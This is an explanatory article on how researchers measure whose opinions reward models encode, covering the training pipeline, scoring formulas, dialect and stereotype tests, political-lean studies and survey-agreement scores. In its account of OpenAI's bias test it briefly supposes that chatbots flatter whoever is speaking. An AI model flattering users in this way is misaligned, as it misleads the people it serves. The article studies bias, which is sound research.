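# Measuring Whose Opinions a Reward Model Encodes

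## What a reward model is and whose judgments go into it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much people would prefer that answer. AI companies use these scores to train the language models behind chatbots, making high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It matters a good deal whose preferences the reward model predicts when a prompt concerns politics, religion or morals, because people disagree about them, but it hardly matters for arithmetic, where nearly everyone prefers the right answer.

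In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave a set of reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One person might answer "Love" and another "Freedom", and neither would be wrong. A reward model still has to give each answer a numerical score, whereas a chatbot could decline to respond. If one answer scores higher, the model is predicting that people would choose it more often. Exact ties are rare because the scores run to several decimals, and even a tie is a prediction that people would split evenly. Asking whose opinions a reward model encodes means asking which people's choices match these predictions.

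### From web text to a trained chatbot

The standard training sequence goes back to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT built at OpenAI and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). They started from GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word from a broad range of internet text, a stage called pretraining. A pretrained model continues text and does little else. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, given a question about the capital of France, it may go on to ask about the capitals of Germany and Italy. The next stage, instruction tuning, teaches the model to respond to a request instead of extending it. Ouyang and colleagues did this by training GPT-3 further on about 13,000 prompts with example answers written by hired contractors.

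The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. Most of the answers came from the instruction-tuned model itself, which limits what a rater can express. Lambert notes that the winning answer need not be correct or even good, only better than the others. If every answer to a question about abortion leans the same way, no ranking of them can record the opposite view.

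Information about how strongly raters felt is mostly lost at this point too. Raters often mark their choice on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", sometimes with a tie in the middle. Developers usually keep only which answer the rater chose before training, so a rater who barely leans towards "Love" counts the same as one who is certain of it. Meta kept some of this information for its Llama 2 models by requiring a wider score gap where raters had felt strongly, but dropped this requirement for Llama 3 when the gains shrank.

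To make the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues removed the instruction-tuned model's final layer, which turns its internal state into next-word probabilities, and had the network output a single number instead. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, while the largest model it helped train had 175 billion. In the last step, the policy, which is the language model in training, wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. No contractors took part in this step, so their opinions reached the policy only through the scores.

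Companies now run many more rounds than this, and for mathematics and code they increasingly replace reward models with automatic checks of the answer. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was trained this way at length, but according to Lambert, its final training stage combined reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. No program can check whether love is greater than freedom, so training on contested questions still depends on somebody's preferences.

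### The formula behind the scores

Nearly all reward models of this type rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning the strengths of two competitors into the chance that one beats the other. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $g$ for the score of answer $y_1$ minus the score of answer $y_2$. The probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

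$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, usually written $\sigma$, of the gap between the two scores. Suppose "Love" scores 2.10 and "Freedom" scores 1.25. The gap is 0.85, and $1/(1 + e^{-0.85})$ is about 0.70, so the reward model predicts that a rater would pick "Love" about 70% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues note that the gap is also the logarithm of the odds, which here are $e^{0.85}$, or about 2.3 to 1.

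Training works backwards from choices to scores. For each pair, with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

With the scores above, a rater who picks "Love" produces a loss of about 0.36, and a rater who picks "Freedom" a loss of about 1.2. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs. If a hundred raters saw this one pair and seventy picked "Love", the average would be lowest at a gap of log(70/30), which is again about 0.85. The gap can therefore, in principle, reflect how a population divides, but not why it divides that way or who is on each side. Seventy people who firmly prefer love and thirty who firmly prefer freedom would give the same gap as a hundred people who all waver and pick love seven times in ten. In practice, hardly any pair gets a hundred raters, so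 the network estimates the split from what it has learned on other pairs.

Only the gap between two scores enters the formula, so adding the same number to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predictions. Scores of 12.10 and 11.25 predict the same 70% as 2.10 and 1.25. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a term $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Its two lemmas state that equivalent functions give the same preference probabilities and the same best policy in the last step of training. Researchers therefore set the overall level of the scores by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero, while *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores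 of all the compared items sum to zero.

When measuring opinions, only differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt are therefore meaningful. If "Love" gets 2.10 on one prompt and "Lower taxes" gets 5.00 on another, the scores don't show which of the two the reward model rates more highly.

The size of those differences matters as well as their direction. Doubling the gap to 1.70 raises the predicted share from 70% to about 85%. A reward model that puts "Love" ahead by 0.1 and another that puts it ahead by 5 agree on the ranking, but the second would pull a policy towards "Love" much harder. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) therefore goes too far in claiming that any two reward models with the same rankings will train a language model to the same outcome. The lemmas of Rafailov and colleagues cover only reward models that differ by a constant shift within a prompt.

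### Implicit rewards, LLM judges and the policy

Some developers skip the separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation, or DPO, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, the policy trains directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers. A reward is still present, though no network outputs it. One computes it from the policy's probabilities:

$$\hat{r}(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

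Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model (normally the instruction-tuned model from which training began), and $\beta$ is a constant that sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference. The full expression has another term that depends only on the prompt and cancels for the reason just given. Substituting these implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss.

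An implicit reward measures how much training has changed the probability a model gives an answer, which is easy to confuse with the final probability. Suppose a policy gives "Love" a probability of 40% and "Freedom" 10%. If the reference model also gave them 40% and 10%, both implicit rewards are zero. If the reference model gave each 10%, the implicit reward for "Love" is clearly higher. A user who talks to the policy would see no difference between these cases. Christian and colleagues extend the idea to any pair of language models. Under mild conditions, one can treat the second model as a version of the first that was trained on a reward, and calculate that reward from the two sets of probabilities, up to a constant for each prompt, even if nobody collected any comparisons.

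An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to compare two answers and name the better one. In a widely used prompt, which Lambert reproduces, the judge must consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore the order and length of the answers, and finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie. Anyone can change the judge's criteria by rewriting those instructions, whereas a trained reward model's criteria are in its weights, and it normally receives only the user's prompt and the answer. The distinction has blurred because developers also train language models specifically to write an evaluation and then a preference, and call these generative reward models.

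The policy is the model that people talk to. It writes answers but doesn't score them. The opinions it expresses may differ from those of the reward model used to train it, because it also keeps tendencies from before that training.

### Three groups who may leave their opinions in the scores

The earliest judgments in a reward model come from the people who wrote the pretraining text. A reward model usually begins as a copy of a language model with one new layer on top, so it starts with all the associations between words and ideas that the language model learned. Training on the comparisons adjusts these associations but does not replace them, and on a subject that the comparisons barely cover, the original associations may determine the score.

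Raters are the second group whose judgments go into a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI. They wrote that their procedure aligned the model to "a specific group of people", mostly these contractors and the researchers. Outsiders can seldom describe the people behind later models in this detail. As of 2026, according to Lambert, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

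The researchers belong on that list because they write the instructions that tell raters what makes an answer better, as OpenAI's staff did for InstructGPT. Their decisions shape the data, and Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sorts those decisions into selecting raters, wording their instructions, checking their work and combining their answers when they disagree.

Coyne mainly argues that developers rarely make clear what raters are for. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what the community thinks. Or they may have some authority of their own, as a small representative body whose decisions bind the company. Whether a measured skew is a problem depends on which role the raters have. If they merely extend the designers' judgment, a reward model that agrees with the designers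 and with few other people is working as intended. If they stand in for the public, the same result is a failure. Measuring a reward model's opinions can establish the skew but not which role the raters had.

### When the rater is a language model

Language models now do much of the rating that people used to do. A human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from a strong language model costs less than a cent, according to Lambert. The practice became popular with Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic. A language model receives a prompt, two answers and one or more principles from a written list, the constitution, and picks the answer that better fits the principles. Its choices then train a reward model just as human choices would. A statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*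 (2026), explains that an AI's probability of preferring one answer replaces the human probability, and that any bias in it can distort what the policy learns.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) found that AI ratings gave results comparable to human ones on summarisation and on helpful and harmless dialogue. This is reassuring about quality but is little evidence about opinions, because two sets of raters can produce equally helpful chatbots and still differ in their views on love and freedom. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. Different people make different errors, which partly cancel out, whereas a single language model repeats the same leanings across millions of pairs.

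Many datasets mix human and language model judgments. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of eight open reward models, people verified some of the annotations and language models curated the rest under human guidance, for a total of 26 million pairs. A language model can also filter choices that others have made. The training data in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) comes from four public collections, one of which contains preferences from professional human annotators. The researchers had a large Qwen model evaluate every pair and discarded those where its preference contradicted the existing label. This removes errors on mathematics problems, but on contested questions it would remove the cases where a person and the model held different views, and the remaining data would still look like human preference data.

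Language models have also begun to write the criteria. Developers now often train on rubrics, which are lists of requirements for a good answer to a particular prompt, and they usually have a language model draft them. The three groups therefore overlap. Coyne points out that people choose the principles in Constitutional AI, but when a language model decides whether an answer is "harmful", it applies a meaning of the word learned from its pretraining text. Most AI raters have also had their own preference training, which relied on other raters and instructions. A skew that enters through an AI rater may therefore have started with people who never saw the prompt, the answers or the guidelines.

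## Reading an opinion from reward scores

Unlike a survey respondent, who can state and explain an opinion, a reward model only returns a number for each answer, so researchers have to decide which patterns in the numbers count as an opinion. One workable definition is that a reward model encodes an opinion on an issue if it consistently scores answers that take one stance above otherwise equivalent answers that take another.

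"Consistently" excludes score gaps that depend on phrasing. Suppose a reward model scores "The minimum wage should rise" above "The minimum wage should not rise", but also scores "Keep the minimum wage where it is" above "Increase the minimum wage". Its scores follow the wording, so there is no stance to report.

Two texts with opposite stances nearly always differ in some other way that can affect their reward scores. One may be longer, contain a "not", or make a false factual claim. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) notes in its review of earlier work that a preference for long answers, for example, tends to survive even when developers balance the lengths in their training data. A score gap is therefore evidence of an opinion only to the extent that the researcher has ruled out other explanations.

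### Stereotypes and dialect are separate matters

A reward model's scores can match or conflict with a social group's opinions. The model can also give high scores to unflattering statements about the group, or low scores to text written in the group's style. Only the match with the group's opinions is evidence of whose opinions the model encodes.

Elle tested stereotypes separately from opinions, using two question sets that earlier researchers had built for language models. In an item from one of them, BBQ, a Christian and a Muslim both run from the scene of a bombing, and the question is which of them probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, unless the text adds that the Christian confessed. A survey question about immigration has no correct answer in this sense. A reward model could closely match Muslims' survey answers and still give the bombing stereotype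 a high score, or it could give every stereotype a low score and match nobody's views.

The two collections give conflicting results. UltraRM, an open reward model with 13 billion parameters, was among the more accurate models on BBQ. But on StereoSet, where each item offers a stereotype, its opposite and an irrelevant sentence, it tended to give the stereotype the highest score. The Beaver reward model never gave its top score to "unknown" on BBQ, but showed no clear preference among the three kinds of sentence on StereoSet. Elle suspects that some of the smaller reward models can't follow the items well enough for their scores to be informative.

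Dialect raises a different problem, because it changes the form of a text but not its content. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. The study took 1,843 examples from RewardBench, a standard test set that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer, and converted them into AAL with software rules. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" All 17 models picked the better answer less often in AAL, by 1 to 7 percentage points and by 4 on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For the iPhone prompt, one model scored a refusal above the answer "1234" in mainstream English and did the reverse in AAL.

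All 17 models also scored the original texts above the converted ones, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, however, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored AAL higher, and two showed no significant difference. Part of the apparent penalty on the dialect may therefore reflect clumsy conversion. In earlier research, AAL-speaking linguistics students rated the results of one set of the conversion rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The human-written pairs also have a weakness. Most were social media posts with no prompt, so Mire and colleagues had to score them as answers to an empty prompt.

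When the prompt was in AAL, all 17 models scored a mainstream English answer above an AAL answer. This isn't clearly a fault. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

None of these results reveals a stance, because the converted texts are meant to make the same claims as the originals. But a researcher who compared scores for statements from different groups, in their own words, to measure stances could mistake a penalty on the dialect for disagreement with the view.

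### Survey options and the problem of scale

The most direct way to read an opinion is to borrow a survey question. Elle used the question as the prompt and each of the survey's options in turn as the answer, then converted the scores into shares with the softmax function. For a question $q$ with a set of options $C$, the share of option $c$ is

$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

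The shares add up to 100%, so one can set them beside the percentages of people who chose each option.

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again. With more, it assumes that the odds between any two options stay the same whatever else is on the list. Suppose "Favour" and "Oppose" get equal scores, so each has a 50% share. Adding a third option, "Support", with the same score raises the share in favour to 67%, although no respondent would change sides because of a synonym. The same distortion can occur when a question offers two degrees of agreement and only one of disagreement.

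The method also assumes that reward models give sensible scores to bare survey options, which don't look much like the chatbot answers in most preference data. Elle's main experiments used a single multiple-choice format, so they can't show how much the format matters.

The size of the scores is a more serious problem. If one reward model scores the three options of a question 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. If another scores them 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the order is the same, but the shares are 37%, 33% and 30%. The first model looks like a population with a clear majority, and the second like one split almost evenly.

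This difference would be informative if both models fit real people's choices well, since the Bradley-Terry formula ties the size of a gap to how people divide. But the spread of scores differs too much among published reward models for them all to fit well. Christian, Kirk and colleagues used ten leading open models to score the same words and word fragments as answers to their question about the greatest thing ever. The variance of the scores ranged from less than 0.001 for ArmoRM to about 12 for a model from the developer Skywork. In the Skywork model, two words one standard deviation apart have a gap of about 3.5, which predicts that 97% of people would prefer the higher-scoring word. In ArmoRM, the same calculation gives a gap of at most about 0.03 and a prediction barely above 50%. For a later version of the Skywork model, with the same developer, base model and size, the prediction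 is 73%.

Human opinion can't have shifted that much between two versions of one product. The spread of the scores must depend heavily on how developers build and train their models. ArmoRM, for instance, assesses several dimensions of an answer separately, so we have little reason to expect its scores to behave like log-odds. When scores are this close together, the softmax gives the answers nearly equal shares on almost any question, so the model looks undecided however it ranks them. Elle found that how closely a reward model matched survey respondents depended mainly on the model and much less on the respondents, which is what one would expect if the scale of the scores were driving the results.

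Researchers can avoid the problem by giving up some information. In their 2026 work on pretraining, Christian and colleagues replaced the scores with ranks, which are the same for 2, 1, 0 as for 0.2, 0.1, 0. But ranks don't show whether a preference is narrow or overwhelming. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of the model's scores keeps some of this information, but the result depends on which texts are used to calculate the standard deviation. Researchers could also divide all the scores by a constant, chosen so that the predicted shares match real splits on questions where many people have made the same comparison. This would preserve the most information, but few preference datasets contain such questions.

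### Matched statements, single words and names

Matched statements avoid the softmax altogether. A researcher writes two statements on the same topic, one for each side, and compares their scores. Over $n$ pairs, with $y_i^L$ the left-leaning and $y_i^R$ the right-leaning statement, the average gap is

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[r(x, y_i^L) - r(x, y_i^R)\right]$$

Differences in length, tone or accuracy mostly cancel out if they favour the left in some pairs and the right in others, but adding more pairs doesn't remove differences that consistently favour one side. For example, if left-leaning statements are usually more cheerful, $\bar{g}$ measures cheerfulness as well as politics. The validity of $\bar{g}$ therefore depends on how well the researcher has matched the statements.

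Christian, Kirk and colleagues scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a one-word answer to the "greatest thing" question, instead of writing answers themselves. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, usually a word or part of one. The Llama 3 models have about 128,000 tokens and Gemma has about 256,000. Because the researchers don't choose the answers, this method can reveal preferences that nobody thought to test. For one model, a word near the top was "sonder", coined in 2012 for the realisation that strangers have lives as complex as one's own. Which words score highest depends partly on the base model.

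The lowest scores are harder to interpret. One model gave them to slurs and words for violence, while another from the same developer gave most of them to fragments of computer code, which scored low because they don't answer the question. Both models also put words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear too often in the rejected, harmful examples of the training data. If so, the low scores reflect the kind of text the words appeared in, which isn't the same as a view about gay people, but they are still worrying in a model that helps train chatbots.

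Reversing the question helps to separate these cases. Many tokens scored badly both as "the best thing ever" and as "the worst thing ever", and a few, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored well as both. A low score can therefore mean that the answer is unsuitable or that the model disfavours it. The same is true of political statements. To interpret a low score for "Abortion should be illegal", one also needs the reward model's score for the opposite statement, and its scores for both statements when the prompt asks for a view to reject.

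Christian and colleagues also compared the models with people. On a website called EloEverything, 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts taken from Wikipedia. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' ranking and 0.55 with one another. Out of some 7,500 items, the users' top choice, "Universe", came around 320th in the models' rankings, while "Black people" was about 200th for the users and 6,600th for the models. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but another chose "Sports bra". The comparison can't show which population the models are closer to, because the users were volunteers whose backgrounds nobody recorded. The results do show that one-word scores are a noisy measure of anything people value, and the strange winners suggest that reward models handle such short answers badly.

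A template lies between these methods. The researcher fixes a sentence and changes only a name in it, such as the country names that Ryan and colleagues (2024) used. If "I come from France" scores above "I come from Kyrgyzstan", length and grammar can't explain much of the gap, but the familiarity of the name might. Christian and colleagues found that more common English words got significantly higher scores as answers to the "greatest thing" question in eight of ten models. After they controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained in five models for "greatest thing" and in eight for "worst thing". A template filled with country names could therefore rank countries partly by how often people write about them. Even without this problem, the score would measure how the model treats the mention of a country, and the opinions it scores highly might be quite different from those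 of the people who live there.

### Left and right in 13,855 pairs of statements

The best-known use of matched statements is in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024). Earlier research had found that language models tend to move to the political left during the training that follows pretraining. That training is meant to make models helpful, harmless and truthful at once, so nobody knew which aim was responsible. Fulay and colleagues tested whether reward models leaned left, and then whether training for truthfulness alone would produce the same lean.

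Fulay and colleagues built their test set, TwinViews-13k, by having GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on matching topics. Two of the researchers read random samples and found no statement on the wrong side. A small language model then gave the left-leaning statements an average probability of 81% of being liberal, but gave the right-leaning ones only 65% of being conservative, so the right-leaning statements were somewhat less typical of their side. One of them defended school choice by appealing to families' values and freedom to choose, which they thought sounded more like the left.

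Three open reward models, trained on ordinary preference data, all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The lean was larger in the larger models, but with only three models, each trained on different data, this could easily be a coincidence.

For the second test, they trained their own reward models from Pythia, a family of language models with public pretraining data, in sizes of 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each of the four training sets contained only true and false answers. TruthfulQA has questions that often lead language models into common errors, FEVER has claims about entities on Wikipedia, and SciQ has science questions. The fourth set held 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini. They trained each of the 12 combinations of size and training set five times, on different splits of the data. In 11 of the 12, the left-leaning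 statements scored higher on average, and the lean was usually stronger in larger models. The 12 results are not independent, because all the models belong to one family and were given the same political test, but their direction is consistent.

Political content in the training sets can't explain the results above, because Fulay and colleagues removed what they found before training those models. They searched each set for political keywords and checked the matches by hand. About 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each other set touched on politics, including 35 science questions about the environment, mostly climate change.

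Writing style was another possible explanation. If false answers and right-leaning statements both contained more negations, for example, a reward model could learn to penalise negation and appear to lean left. To test this, the researchers trained a very simple classifier on each set, using only sequences of up to three words. On the facts written by language models, the classifier leaned the same way as the reward models, so style may explain that result. On the other three sets, its leanings had no clear relation to those of the reward models. This makes simple word patterns an unlikely explanation for those results, but the classifier would miss subtler qualities such as a confident or resentful tone.

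A regression then broke the results down by topic. Each topic's coefficient is an adjustment to the overall lean, so the two have to be added to get the lean for that topic. The table below gives these sums for seven of the 15 topics. A negative number means the left-leaning statements scored higher.

| Topic | Three open reward models | Truth-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
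| Animal rights | −1.36 | −0.01 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Taxation was the only topic on which both groups of models scored the right-leaning statements higher, and the difference was small. The open models' lean was strongest on climate change and animal rights. The truth-trained models' lean was strongest on labour unions, only moderate on climate change and almost absent on animal rights, so training for truth can't simply have reproduced the open models' pattern. The two columns have different scales, so readers can compare the order of the topics but not the size of the numbers. Scale also affects the results within each column, because the regression allows for each model's average score but not for its spread, which gives models with widely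 spread scores more influence.

These gaps may not be about politics at all, since many of the statements make factual claims as well as taking a side. In a sample pair on clean energy, the left-leaning statement is that investment will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that subsidies distort the market and waste public money. A reward model trained to recognise truth might, rightly or wrongly, score one of these higher for factual accuracy, and the gap would still register as a political lean. The statements also differ in tone. The left-leaning one is hopeful and the right-leaning one is a complaint, and Christian and colleagues later found that reward models generally score positive words higher when the question is positive.

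A researcher could remove most of the factual content by testing statements of pure value, such as whether the state should ever execute a murderer. A researcher could also write true and false statements for each side and check whether the left lean persists among equally true statements. Training the same Pythia models to prefer the false answers would help too. If a concern for truth produces the lean, these models should lean right. If they also leaned left, the cause would more likely be something learned in pretraining. Fulay and colleagues tried none of this and left the origin of the lean open. They showed only that reward models of that generation scored typical left-leaning statements above typical right-leaning ones, and that removing openly political training material did not prevent it.

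### Leaning, even-handedness and disagreement with the public

AI companies' own tests of political bias examine the policy rather than the reward model, and mostly check whether it treats the two sides alike. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, for example one request to argue for the Democrats' health policy and one to argue for the Republicans'. Another language model judges whether the two answers are equally thorough and helpful, and separately records refusals and mentions of opposing arguments. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, Grok 4 in 96%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

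A model could pass this test and still have strong opinions, because it may be able to write a good essay for a policy it doesn't favor. It could also fail without preferring either policy, since it might happen to write a poor essay for one of them.

The Democratic and Republican essays answer different prompts, so their reward scores aren't comparable. To apply the test to a reward model, one would measure, for each prompt, how far a thorough essay scores above a half-hearted one or a refusal. An even-handed reward model would show similar gaps for both parties.

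OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses a test closer to ordinary conversation, with about 500 questions. Each of 100 topics has five questions, phrased from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Only the third fault, stating opinions, is close to what a measure of a reward model's lean would capture. Bias scores run from 0 to 1. The worst average for an older model was 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Emotionally charged liberal questions drew more biased answers than charged conservative ones. Some of this could come from a chatbot flattering whoever is speaking, so it doesn't prove a left-wing stance.

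Both companies used language models as graders. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgments, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. This agreement shows that the graders are consistent, but they may make the same mistakes. They also disagreed about what counts as even-handed. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The graders differed most on Llama 4, the model with the lowest score.

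A 2026 dispute shows how much measures of political bias can differ. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, tested the leading chatbots for the Washington Post and counted how often each gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports 43% for Claude Opus 4.8. Even Grok 4.3, which Elon Musk has promoted as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, gave only left-leaning arguments more often than only right-leaning ones.

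The newspaper had told the chatbots to answer in no more than 30 words. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, describes repeating the test and relaxing the conditions one at a time. The share of purely left-leaning answers from GPT-5.5 fell to 62% without the word limit, and to 34% without any of the newspaper's style instructions. The last step dropped questions on which one of the two answers had little support in its own party, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. The share was then 15.8% for GPT-5.5 and zero for Claude Opus 4.8.

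These figures measure one-sidedness. In the post, two stronger models also graded the same answers for overall leaning, and they placed 67% of GPT-5.5's answers left of centre, though most only moderately. GPT-5.5 was therefore usually willing to give both sides but usually leaned left. For Claude Opus 4.8, 81% of answers favoured neither side. A reward model's preference between two statements corresponds to the 67% figure for overall leaning, and the 15.8% figure for one-sidedness is of little use in predicting it.

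Even a model with no measurable lean would not be neutral in every sense. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* points out that a moderate view is a political position. Andrew Hall, a political economist who measures the slant that users perceive in chatbots, says in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article that a neutral stance may favour the status quo.

A reward model can have no political lean and still differ from public opinion. Suppose 70% of the adults in a country prefer the left-leaning statement in a pair. A model that gives both statements the same score predicts an even split, so it has no lean but is 20 points away from public opinion. A model that scores the left-leaning statement higher by 0.85 predicts 70%, so it leans left but matches the public. In a country where only 30% prefer that statement, the first model would still be off by 20 points, and the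 second would be off by 40.

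## Agreement with the survey answers of a population

Measuring whose opinions a reward model matches requires data on how large numbers of people answer the same questions. Pollsters already collect this data. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) turned 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, into a test for language models. Elle later adapted the test to reward models.

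The test, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, religion, science and personal relationships. Thousands of Americans typically answered each Pew poll. They also reported their age, income, religion, party and other traits, which makes it possible to calculate how 60 groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over, answered. A group's opinion distribution on a question is the share of its members who chose each option. The polls reach too many of some kinds of people and too few of others, so Santurkar and colleagues used Pew's weights to correct the shares.

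To get a language model's opinion distribution, they gave it a question with lettered options and recorded the probability of each letter being the next token. They then left out the option of refusing to answer and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. For reward models, Elle used the softmax shares described earlier.

### The agreement score and its two distances

The agreement score is one minus the distance between two opinion distributions, averaged over the questions:

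$$A(D_1, D_2) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left[ 1 - \frac{d\big(D_1(q), D_2(q)\big)}{d_{\max}} \right]$$

Here $D_1(q)$ and $D_2(q)$ are the two distributions on question $q$, $Q$ is the set of questions, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible value of the distance $d$. A score of 1 means the distributions are identical on every question.

The choice of distance depends on whether the options have an order. Suppose a question has four options running from "A great deal" to "Not at all", and everyone in a group chooses "A great deal". A model that puts all its probability on the neighbouring option, "A fair amount", should score better than one that puts it all on "Not at all". The Wasserstein distance achieves this by measuring how much of one distribution has to move, and how many steps, to turn it into the other. For $N$ ordered options, it is

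$$W(D_1, D_2) = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \left| F_1(i) - F_2(i) \right|$$

where $F(i)$ is the total share of the first $i$ options. With four options the maximum is 3. The model that chose "A fair amount" is one step away, which gives an agreement of 0.67, and the model that chose "Not at all" is three steps away, which gives 0.

This distance treats every pair of neighbouring options as equally far apart, although some pairs may be much closer in meaning than others. It also requires every option to have a place on the scale. Some Pew questions end with an option such as "Neither", which doesn't belong at the end of the scale, so Santurkar and colleagues placed it at the average position of the other options.

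Other questions have no order at all, for example when people choose among several chatbot answers. The Jensen-Shannon distance suits these cases because it only compares the shares of each option. It first averages the two distributions to get $M$, then measures how far each is from that average:

$$J(D_1, D_2) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} K(D_1, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} K(D_2, M)}, \qquad K(D, M) = \sum_i D_i \log_2 \frac{D_i}{M_i}$$

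The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no options. In the example above, both models would be at a distance of 1 from the group, which is why this measure is misleading for ordered options. Some researchers report the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the square of this distance and makes small differences look smaller.

### What feedback training did to language models

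Santurkar and colleagues tested nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Some were base models, which are only pretrained, and others were trained further on human demonstrations or preferences. All nine were further from the American public's opinions than the least typical of the 60 groups. Most agreed with the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

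The base models were closest to people with low incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to liberal, well-educated and well-off people, while AI21's feedback-trained model still resembled the base models. This became the best-known result of the study, but the shift toward well-off people was only relative. Agreement with people earning under $30,000 fell from 0.801 for OpenAI's base model davinci to 0.692 for the feedback-trained text-davinci-003, while agreement with those earning $100,000 or more fell less, from 0.777 to 0.708.

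Absolute agreement is how close a model is to a group, and relative agreement is how close it is to that group compared with other groups. The model text-davinci-003 was a worse match for rich Americans than davinci was in absolute terms, but it had shifted towards them relative to other groups.

Agreement fell partly because text-davinci-003 gave one option a probability above 99% on most questions. For instance, it gave approval of Joe Biden a probability above 99%, although Democrats were divided. Its answers resembled the most common answers of liberals and moderates but did not reflect the variety of opinion within those groups.

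These models date from 2022 or earlier, but newer ones show the same narrowing. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo et al., 2026) compared three recent base models with their post-trained versions. The models answered 59 Pew questions about economics without seeing the options, so they could not favor a particular letter. The study collected 100 free-text answers to each question and used a language model to match every answer to an option. When the results are converted to agreement scores, the base models score about 0.87 with the American public. Two of the post-trained models score only 0.78 and the third 0.86, even though their prompt asked for the full range of American opinion.

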